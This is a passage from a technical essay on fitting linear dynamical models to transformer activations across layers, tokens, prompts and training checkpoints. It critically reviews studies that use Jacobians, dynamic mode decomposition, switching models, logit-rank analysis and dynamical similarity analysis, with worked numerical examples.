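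They also multiplied the Jacobians from layer ℓ to the top, which shows how a small change at layer ℓ affects the final vector. They summarised each product by its effective rank, exp(−Σ p_i ln p_i), where p_i is the i-th squared singular value divided by the sum of them all. For Llama, the effective rank was about 436 for the last layer alone and 6.7 for all 32 layers. It was 5.9 for Gemma's 42 layers and about 42 for OLMo.

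The effective rank does fall, but the calculation for Llama kept only the 512 largest singular values, so the true figure for a single layer may be much higher than 436. The paper's statement that only about seven input directions survive is too strong, because a low effective rank doesn't mean that other directions have no effect. For example, a map that multiplies one direction by 10 and another by 1 has an effective rank of only 1.06, although changes in both directions reach the output.

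To find the cause of the collapse, Fernando and Guitchounts removed the non-normal part of each layer's average Jacobian and left its eigenvalues unchanged. The effective rank of the whole stack rose from 7.1 to 45.4 in Llama, and by factors of 5.7 and 6.6 in the other two models. When they instead replaced the non-normal part in Llama with random numbers of the same overall size, the effective rank rose to 216, so the collapse depends on the particular structure that training gave the layers. These results also mean that a fit could recover every layer's eigenvalues correctly and still misjudge by a factor of six how many directions get through the stack.

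Fernando and Guitchounts computed these Jacobians by passing each token's vector through each block alone, so the token could attend only to itself. The Jacobians therefore leave out the influence of other tokens and exaggerate the token's influence on itself, because in real text it would share attention with the rest of the prompt. When a network reads a whole document, the Jacobians of its layers could be more or less non-normal than these.

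### What this implies for partial recordings

Non-normality is a concern because, in a partial fit, it can add the influence of hidden units to the estimated influence of recorded ones. The earlier formula also holds at each layer ℓ, where this error is (A_ℓ)_oh S_ho S_oo⁻¹. Here o and h again mark the recorded and hidden units, A_ℓ acts on all the units, and S is now their covariance across prompts at that layer.

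Symmetric networks with equal noise are protected against false slow modes, but they lose this protection when layers differ, because S then depends on the earlier layers rather than the current matrix. Suppose a layer multiplies each of two units by 0.5 and adds 0.4 times the other unit, so that its eigenvalues are 0.9 and 0.1. If the second unit is hidden and tends to be twice as large as the first, the fitted value for the first is 0.5 + 0.4 × 2 = 1.3. The fit indicates growth even though the layer is symmetric and shrinks every perturbation. Near-symmetry alone therefore does not protect late layers from this error.

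However, we can't convert a non-normality of 0.91 into an expected error. The proofs about false slow modes assume that the same matrix acts repeatedly until the activity reaches a steady state, but a stack of 32 different layers never reaches one. The comparable mistake across depth would be overestimating how much of a change at layer 5 survives to layer 30. Anyone with an open model could measure this error directly by hiding some units, fitting the layer-varying model to the rest, and comparing its predictions with real interventions.

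### Variance and influence

People call transformer activity low-dimensional in two senses. The activations may vary along only a few directions from prompt to prompt, or only a few directions may have much influence on the output. The effective rank of 6.7 measures influence on the output. Fernando and Guitchounts (2025) measured variance and found that fewer principal components explained the same share of it in later layers than in early ones. Dhor and Chen also measured variance, and found that the attention outputs at one layer of Qwen3-8B-Base had an effective rank of 10.8 out of 4,096.

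Subspace identification finds directions whose values at lower layers covary with activations at higher ones. It can detect a direction only if the activation along it varies across prompts and either persists or affects something in the recording. A component that the skip connection carries all the way up the network will therefore look important even if no later block uses it.

For example, suppose component a has variance 100 and a weight of 0.01 in the output, while component b has variance 0.01 and a weight of 10. Both pass from layer to layer unchanged. Their covariances between layers are 100 and 0.01, so the method would keep a and almost certainly discard b as noise, even though b accounts for 99 percent of the variance in the output. If the logs include the network's outputs, we can use only those outputs as the rows of the Hankel matrix and rescale the earlier activity so that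 all its directions have equal variance. Components a and b then score 0.1 and 1, so b correctly ranks above a. Neither version can detect a direction that never varies across the recorded prompts, even if changing the activity along it would change the output completely.

Dhor and Chen prove a related result: principal components cannot coincide with the eigenvectors of a non-normal matrix, because principal components are always orthogonal and those eigenvectors are not. The proof doesn't determine which set is more useful. In their test on a known circuit that identifies which person a sentence refers to, the eigenvectors predicted the effects of deleting directions better than random directions did, but worse than principal components. Variance can therefore be a reasonable guide to influence, at least for one well-studied task.

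In 2025, Fernando and Guitchounts moved Llama's state to various points in the plane of the two largest principal components while the model processed one test sentence. After moves at layers 7, 15 and 23, the state tended to return towards its normal path. Moves at the first and last layers had much more lasting effects. These results suggest that large displacements along the directions of greatest variance sometimes have little influence later on.

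### Networks that reuse a block

A fixed A is more plausible in a network that applies the same block many times. In *Block-Recurrent Dynamics in ViTs*, Jacobs, Fel and colleagues (2025) tested how closely ordinary vision transformers, which process an image as a sequence of patches, resemble such a network. They divided the 12 layers of a DINOv2 model into groups with similar activations and trained one new block per group to reproduce the original activations at every layer when applied repeatedly. Two blocks, used seven and five times, kept 96 percent of the original ImageNet classification accuracy, and three blocks kept 98 percent. Replacing a layer of the original network with another from the same group did little harm, but using one from a different group ruined the accuracy.

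The repeated map was not completely fixed, because each block also received the index of the current layer and rescaled its activity accordingly. This seems to have mattered little, since adding the index at an intermediate stage of development raised accuracy only from 72.7 to 75.2 percent. Untrained vision transformers were even easier to rebuild in this way, which is a better reason for caution because it means some of the repetition comes from the architecture rather than from training. Reusing a nonlinear block also doesn't imply a constant A, since the block's Jacobian changes with the state.

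When Jacobs and colleagues trained the blocks only to predict the next layer from the true current one, the rebuilt network reached 3.9 percent accuracy when it ran on its own outputs. Training the blocks on their own outputs as well raised this to 72.7 percent. Estimating each A_ℓ from neighbouring layers alone is also a one-step fit, and its errors could accumulate in the same way. The extended S3ID loss includes covariances between distant layers, which should partly protect against this.

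Jacobs and colleagues also fitted a single linear map to the whole depth of a larger DINOv2 model, using dynamic mode decomposition with ten dimensions. The eigenvalues lay just inside the unit circle and close to +1, which they interpret as weak contraction. These values are hard to interpret as time constants because Jacobs and colleagues had averaged the state over tokens of each type and scaled it to length 1 at every layer. The scaling removes most growth and decay, so any path that turns slowly would give eigenvalues near 1, whatever mechanism produced it.

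Some language models, called looped models, reuse a block by design, which makes them better suited to subspace identification. Every pass uses the same weights, so if the activity is roughly stationary, the covariance again depends only on the lag. A pair of units recorded on any two passes s steps apart can then fill an entry of the lag-s covariance matrix. Researchers can also run more passes. If the state settles at a fixed point for each prompt, small deviations from that point follow δ(k+1) = J δ(k), where J is the block's Jacobian at that point.

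However, the fixed point differs between prompts, and J may too. Pooling the prompts could then give a false eigenvalue near 1, as in the attention example, unless we first subtract each prompt's fixed point. Analysing only the changes between steps would also remove the fixed point, but it would discard the state's location, which can matter. In *Reasoning Errors Have a Region and a Direction* (2026), a classifier given only layer-to-layer changes answered 62.2 percent of science questions correctly, compared with 68.6 percent for one given a single layer's state.

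Extra passes are of limited help. A deviation that halves on every pass falls below 0.1 percent of its original size after ten, so a longer recording mostly shows a network at rest. Someone who can run the model can disturb the state again every few passes, but someone with only the logs needs many prompts and has to use the first few passes of each.

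## Measurements across tokens, prompts and training runs

A constant matrix A is more plausible from token to token than from layer to layer, but every step brings in a new token, so the network never runs without external input.

### What a constant A leaves out

Structure in the text can end up in A, as with any unmeasured input. A further problem arises when the network writes the text, because each token then depends on the state that produced it.

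Suppose the network's state follows x(t+1) = 0.5 x(t) + u(t), where u(t) is the effect of the new token. If someone else wrote the text and u(t) is unrelated to the state and to earlier tokens, the fitted eigenvalue is 0.5. If the network writes the text and its choices make u(t) equal to 0.4 x(t) plus noise, the fitted eigenvalue is 0.9. The time constant rises from 1.4 to 9.5 tokens, although the weights are the same. A log of documents that a model read and a log of replies that it wrote can therefore give different estimates of A, and a single A stitched from both would fit neither.

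Treating the tokens as a measured input helps only if the state doesn't fully determine them. If u(t) were exactly 0.4 x(t), no amount of data would be enough to tell how much of the 0.9 came from the network's internal dynamics and how much from its output being fed back as input. Sampling the tokens randomly makes the two contributions easier to separate.

Attention causes a different problem because it lets a transformer retrieve information directly from an earlier token's vector, so the vectors in between don't have to carry it. A story might introduce a character's name and not use it again for 500 tokens. A linear model can retain the name only through a component that decays very slowly, and even with an eigenvalue of 0.999, only 61 percent of that component remains after 500 steps.

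The statistics of the activations also drift. If the drift depends only on position, we can remove it by subtracting each unit's average at that position across many prompts. Changes of topic are harder because they occur at different positions in different documents. If a unit's average level jumps to an unrelated value every 100 tokens, its covariance gains a part that shrinks steadily to zero at lag 100. The algorithm would represent this part with slow modes, which describe the documents' structure rather than memory in the network.

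Units with extreme activations can also dominate the fit, because S3ID minimises squared errors in the covariances. Suppose one of 4,096 units has a standard deviation of 100, the others have a standard deviation of 1, and a typical lagged correlation among those others is 0.03. Missing the extreme unit's covariance with itself by 1.2 percent of its variance then adds as much to the total squared error as setting every covariance among the other 4,095 units to zero.

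Dividing each unit's activity by its standard deviation solves this if the activity is extreme throughout. If it is extreme only at the first token of each text, the standard deviation mostly reflects that token, and the division shrinks the unit's activity everywhere else to almost nothing. Leaving out the first token is better in that case.

### A small disturbance in a chain of thought

In *Chaos in reason*, Jaca, Török and Benedek (2026) measured how a small disturbance develops while a model generates text. They used DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Qwen-1.5B, a small model that generates written reasoning, and always selected the most likely token. They made tiny random changes to the vectors that represent the prompt, then compared the hidden states of the resulting runs.

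In about 90 percent of the pairs, both runs produced the same tokens for a while, and the distance between their hidden states could shrink. Eventually the disturbance changed one token, after which the texts diverged and the distance increased sharply.

In a linear model, a small difference δ between two runs follows δ(t+1) = A δ(t), so it changes smoothly and in proportion to its initial size. This is compatible with the quiet phase but not with the jump. Jaca and colleagues fitted exponential growth to the distances, but the fits were generally poor. They interpret the results as signs of chaos.

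A more modest interpretation is that the network responds smoothly until a discrete choice changes. In the middle layers, the size of a disturbance was almost exactly proportional to its initial size. But any smooth function behaves this way for small enough changes, so the proportionality doesn't show that the network responds linearly to large ones.

The jump cannot happen if both runs read the same fixed text. Anyone recording different units in separate runs should therefore save the text from the first run and use it as input to the others, because a tiny numerical difference may change the text if the model generates it again.

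Jaca and colleagues also limited attention to the most recent tokens. When each token could attend only to itself, the runs never diverged, because nothing carried the disturbance forward. With a very short window they diverged almost at once, but with an intermediate window they stayed together, because the disturbed prompt left the window before it changed any token. With a long window they diverged, but later than with the very short one.

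They conclude that a single hidden vector is only part of the system's state, which also depends on earlier vectors that the model can attend to. A Hankel matrix with ten lags covers only ten tokens of this history. These experiments used one small model, but a second model gave similar results when they varied the window.

### A separate matrix for each text

*DMDIntel* fits a separate matrix A to each text, so no fit has to account for differences between texts. The researchers fine-tuned three networks to classify product reviews as positive or negative, posts as hateful or normal, and Reddit titles as fake or genuine. For each task, they used 1,000 test texts of 15 to 100 tokens. They recorded the feed-forward block's output h(t) at each token t in one layer, and used dynamic mode decomposition to fit h(t+1) = A h(t). They also tried the Hankel version of dynamic mode decomposition.

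The purpose was to find the tokens that matter most for the classification. The method picks five leading modes of A and ranks each token by how strongly the change in the hidden state at that token points along them. The researchers compared this ranking with one made by GPT-4.1. The table shows recall, the share of GPT-4.1's important tokens that the method found, with the result for principal component analysis (PCA) in parentheses:

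| Texts | Llama-3.2-3B | Qwen3-4B | Mistral-7B |
|---|---|---|---|
| Negative reviews | 0.68 (0.66) | 0.69 (0.69) | 0.68 (0.65) |
| Positive reviews | 0.76 (0.73) | 0.76 (0.74) | 0.75 (0.70) |
| Hateful posts | 0.64 (0.60) | 0.64 (0.60) | 0.65 (0.67) |
| Fake titles | 0.76 (0.70) | 0.75 (0.68) | 0.74 (0.72) |

The method outperforms PCA by a small margin, although the abstract states that it outperforms PCA and two other techniques "by far". The researchers also reported the best of four variants for each task. PCA ignores token order when it chooses its directions, so this small margin gives little evidence that the dynamics matter. The Hankel version did best on reviews and the ordinary version did best on the other two tasks, but with the same rule for choosing modes, adding delays changed recall by at most 0.02.

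GPT-4.1's rankings agreed fairly well with those of human annotators, so they probably reflect which tokens a reader would find important, but the network may use different ones. A more direct test of which tokens the network uses is to blank out the top-ranked ones and measure how far its accuracy falls. In nine comparisons with PCA and a gradient-based method, accuracy fell the most with DMDIntel's rankings in two and the least in four.

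None of these scores measures whether A predicts later states. The paper reports that the fitted modes reproduce the hidden states of the same texts used for the fit with an error of 6 to 13 percent, and concludes that the linear approximation is quite accurate. But a text of 100 tokens supplies only 99 pairs of successive vectors, each with thousands of entries, while A has millions of entries. Some A would therefore map every vector exactly to the next one even if the entries were random. A fairer test would fit A to the first 70 tokens and predict the other 30.

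The eigenvalues are just as uncertain. They differed considerably between the three networks for the same sentence. This could reflect real differences between the networks or overfitting. *ReLaX* (2025) warns that dynamic mode decomposition often gives spurious eigenvalues for complex systems.

*DMDIntel* reports a finding that is useful for stitching. Before fitting, it subtracted the vector that the instructions alone produced, and its results for reviews were much worse without this step. A vector present at every token looks like a component with an eigenvalue of 1, so it makes sense to remove it first.

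### One matrix for a mixture of prompts

Pooling many texts gives far more data, but the dynamics may differ between them. Suppose a latent component has eigenvalue 0.9 in half of the prompts and 0.5 in the other half, with variance 1 in both. The pooled covariance at lag s is (0.9^s + 0.5^s)/2, which is half the covariance in the earlier example of a single unit that depends on two components. A model with n = 2 recovers both eigenvalues, but it has both components active in every prompt, when each prompt has only one.

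This is true of mixtures in general. If a share π_k of the prompts follows the matrix A_k with latent covariance Π_k, and C is the same for all of them, the pooled covariance is

Λ(s) = Σ_k π_k C A_k^s Π_k Cᵀ

If each kind of prompt has its own dynamics matrix (A₁, A₂ and so on), a single larger system can give exactly the same covariances. Its state has one block for each kind of prompt, and its matrix has A₁, A₂ and so on along the diagonal. A fit can therefore recover the covariances, and even the correct eigenvalues, but get the mechanism wrong. The larger state also makes stitching harder because the shared units have to determine every block.

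If n is too small for all the blocks, the fit is a compromise between them. In the example with two eigenvalues, regressing each state on the previous one gives 0.7. If the prompts with eigenvalue 0.9 have variance 4 instead of 1, the result is 0.82, because prompts with more variance get more weight. Longer prompts also get more weight, because they supply more pairs of consecutive steps.

One remedy is to fit a separate model to each kind of prompt. *Low-Cost Black-Box Detection of LLM Hallucinations via Dynamical System Prediction* (2026) does this with embeddings of text, fitting one matrix to accurate responses and another to hallucinated ones. It then runs a new response through both models to classify it. Any two samples of text would give somewhat different matrices, so a difference between the matrices is not enough to show that the dynamics differ. One would have to compare it with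 the difference between matrices fitted to two random halves of the accurate responses.

### Switching between matrices while reasoning

The dynamics can also change within a single text. For *A Statistical Physics of Language Model Reasoning*, Carson and Reisizadeh (2025) collected about 9,800 reasoning traces from eight language models. They recorded the final layer's vector at the end of each sentence, which gave about 40,000 sentence-to-sentence transitions.

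A single matrix with a constant offset explained about 51 percent of the variance in the next vector. The prediction errors formed several clusters, which suggested that the traces moved between different regimes. A switching model with four regimes, each with its own matrix acting on 40 latent dimensions, explained about 68 percent of the variance on traces left out of the fit.

This is the clearest measurement of what a constant A loses, but there are three reasons for caution. Carson and Reisizadeh discarded transitions in which the vector changed little, and their 40 dimensions contain only about half of the variance. They also infer the current regime with an algorithm that normally uses both earlier and later states. Their formula uses only states up to the present, but if the calculation also used later ones, the 68 percent would be too high.

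Harrasse, Lan and colleagues (2026), in *Reasoning Fine-Tuning Induces Persistent Latent Policy States*, fitted similar models to four pairs of networks with 1.5 to 32 billion parameters. Each pair was a base network and a version of it trained to reason. Models with a few regimes again predicted the next sentence's state better than a single linear model did.

When they shuffled the sentences, the switching model lost this advantage and did worse than the linear one. This is a valuable control because a switching model can find clusters in almost any data. Predictions also worsened when they assigned the regimes at random, but this is less informative because they had fitted the original assignment to the data.

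In the reasoning version of Llama-3.1-8B, the regime stayed the same from one sentence to the next 82 percent of the time, compared with 70 percent in the base model. Regimes therefore lasted about 5.6 sentences on average in the reasoning version and 3.3 in the base model. Qwen2.5-14B showed practically no difference between versions. Harrasse and colleagues also report that transplanting the fitted dynamics of reasoning models into base models improved performance on hard problems, which comes closer to testing the mechanism than any prediction score does.

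Stitching with regimes would require more data, because the logs would need enough sentences from each regime to estimate its matrix.

### A separate matrix for each token

A more radical alternative gives every token its own matrix. It comes from studying a language model only through its predictions. In *Sequences of Logits Reveal the Low Rank Structure of Language Models*, Golowich, Liu and Shetty (2025) build an analogue of the Hankel matrix for text. Each row is a history, meaning text the model has read. Each column pairs a future, meaning text that follows the history, with a candidate next token. Each entry is the log probability of that token given the history followed by the future, minus the average log probability over all tokens.

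In an ordinary Hankel matrix, an entry depends only on the sum of its row and column indices. Here it depends only on the combined text and the candidate token, so the history "the cat" with the future "sat on" gives the same entries as "the cat sat" with "on". The rank is the number of quantities about the history needed to predict the model's behaviour after any future, which is what n means in subspace identification.

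Golowich and colleagues used up to 10,000 histories and 10,000 futures, with 50 likely tokens for each future. For OLMo-7b, a language model with seven billion parameters, the i-th singular value was roughly proportional to i^(−0.536). Most of the other exponents were also slightly above 0.5 in magnitude. A power-law curve like this has no sharp drop that would indicate a natural value for n.

The value 0.5 matters because the error of a low-rank approximation depends on the sum of the squared singular values it leaves out. If the exponent is below 0.5, the rank needed for a given relative error grows in proportion to the size of the matrix. If it is above 0.5, the sum stays bounded as the matrix grows, so a fixed rank is enough. Golowich and colleagues therefore describe the matrices as approximately low-rank.

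The fixed rank could be enormous in practice. With an exponent of 0.536, the relative error falls as the rank to the power −0.036, so halving the error requires a rank about 230 million times as large. The exponent is also only slightly above 0.5, and its fitted value tended to decrease slightly as the matrices grew.

*Provably Learning from Modern Language Models via Low Logit Rank* (2025), by the same researchers, reports another measurement, using OLMo2-1b and texts of up to 20 tokens. Between ranks 5 and 500, the average absolute error fell roughly as the −0.1 power of the rank. At that rate, halving the error requires about a thousand times the rank. A small model can partly capture the structure in the predictions, but these measurements don't support the idea that a few dozen latent dimensions contain nearly all of it.

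If the rank is exactly n, there is an equivalent linear model with n latent dimensions. After the token z, its state changes according to

x(t) = A_z x(t−1)

and a softmax of B x(t) gives the probabilities of the next token. Golowich and colleagues prove that a language model for texts of fixed length can take this form exactly when the matrix has rank at most n wherever one divides the text into history and future. Their general version also lets A_z and B depend on the position in the text, although a state larger by a factor of the text's length can avoid this.

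An ordinary linear model with tokens as measured inputs is a special case in which every token applies the same A and only the added vector differs. But some words may act more like multiplication. Suppose one latent component records whether a statement is positive or negative, and the word "not" reverses its sign. If one token in 20 is "not" and the others leave the component alone, its covariance across s tokens falls as 0.9^s. Subspace identification therefore finds a decay with a time constant of 9.5 tokens, although the component's magnitude never changes. The same error occurs with the randomly switching variable, but here someone who knows the tokens can correct it.

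With 100 latent dimensions and a vocabulary of 100,000 tokens, the correction increases the number of matrix entries to estimate from 10,000 for a single A to a billion for the matrices A_z. Rare tokens would not appear often enough to estimate their matrices, so one would have to group similar tokens.

The theorem concerns the model's predictions and doesn't show that the residual stream follows these equations. Filling in the matrix also requires running the model on every combination of history and future. An ordinary log usually contains only one future for each history, so nearly all of the matrix's entries would be missing.

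### Checkpoints and random seeds

Checkpoints from a single training run have the same units, although a unit's role may gradually change. The dynamics also change. Golowich and colleagues found an exponent of 0.374 for OLMo-1b before training, which means that the matrix was not approximately low-rank. The error of a low-rank approximation then fell sharply early in training and rose slowly afterwards. A single A, or even a single n, is therefore unlikely to describe a whole training run.

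Suppose a log covers units 1 to 2,500 at one checkpoint and units 2,001 to 4,096 at a later one. Comparing the 500 shared units helps show whether it is reasonable to stitch the two recordings together. If the prompts are the same, these units' lagged covariances should agree to within sampling error. A clear disagreement means the dynamics, or the way the units depend on them, have changed. Agreement supports stitching but doesn't rule out a change that affects only the other units.

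Networks trained from different random seeds share no units, and there is no single network to reconstruct. One can still ask whether the networks have similar dynamics.

Dynamical similarity analysis (DSA), which Ostrow and colleagues introduced in 2023, answers this without matching units. For each network, it builds a Hankel matrix of delayed activations, keeps the leading singular vectors, and fits a matrix A that predicts their next values from the current ones. It then calculates the distance

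d = min over orthogonal Q of ‖A₁ − Q A₂ Qᵀ‖

This is the difference that remains after rotating or reflecting one set of latent coordinates to match the other as closely as possible. Earlier, M could be any invertible matrix, but a rotation or reflection is enough here because the singular vectors give uncorrelated coordinates with equal variance.

DSA can detect differences between systems that have the same eigenvalues. Suppose one fit gives a matrix with rows (0.5, 0) and (0, 0.5), and the other gives (0.5, 1) and (0, 0.5). All the eigenvalues are 0.5, but in the second system one component affects the other. No rotation removes this connection, and the DSA distance is 1.

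Nejatbakhsh, Geadah and colleagues (2024), in *Comparing Noisy Neural Population Dynamics Using Optimal Transport Distances*, tested DSA on three simulated systems: one with two stable points, one with a line attractor and one with a single resting point. They adjusted the inputs and noise until all three had the same average activity and covariances at each moment. DSA distinguished the systems when the number of delays and the rank were well chosen, but could fail otherwise.

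Average activity is not enough to separate a network's dynamics from its input, even in a linear system, because the average m follows m(t) = A m(t−1) + b(t), where A describes the dynamics and b is the input. A constant average of 1 could come from A = 0.9 with an input of 0.1, or from A = 0.5 with an input of 0.5. Nejatbakhsh and colleagues also found that DSA doesn't distinguish systems that differ only in their level of noise. This is expected because scaling up all the noise in a linear system doesn't change A.

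Finding the best Q is slow, which makes it hard to compare many checkpoints or seeds. Behrad, Ostrow and colleagues propose three faster ways to find it in *Fast dynamical similarity analysis* (2025). The original method typically restores exact orthogonality after every step, while one of the new ones instead penalizes departures from it. They report that their method was faster than conventional dynamical comparisons in every test, and more accurate than methods that compare only the geometry of the activity. The tests used simulated systems and recurrent networks, not transformers.

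The fast version also chooses the rank automatically. It keeps singular values larger than their median times a factor that depends on the shape of the matrix. On data from the three-variable Lorenz system, spread over 128 channels with moderate noise, it correctly chose three dimensions.

This rule assumes that most of the singular values are noise, which may not be true of a language model's activations. If their i-th singular value were proportional to i^(−0.536), the rule would keep about 7 percent of the singular values in a square matrix of any size. Doubling the size of the matrix would then double the chosen rank, so two networks would have to be compared using the same amount of data.

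DSA can compare two networks from partial recordings with no overlap, provided that each recording's units determine that network's latent state. But if both networks process the same text, correlations between the text's tokens affect both of the matrices that DSA compares and make the networks look similar. The distance between two trained networks therefore means little unless it is clearly smaller than the distance from either one to an untrained network that processes the same text.
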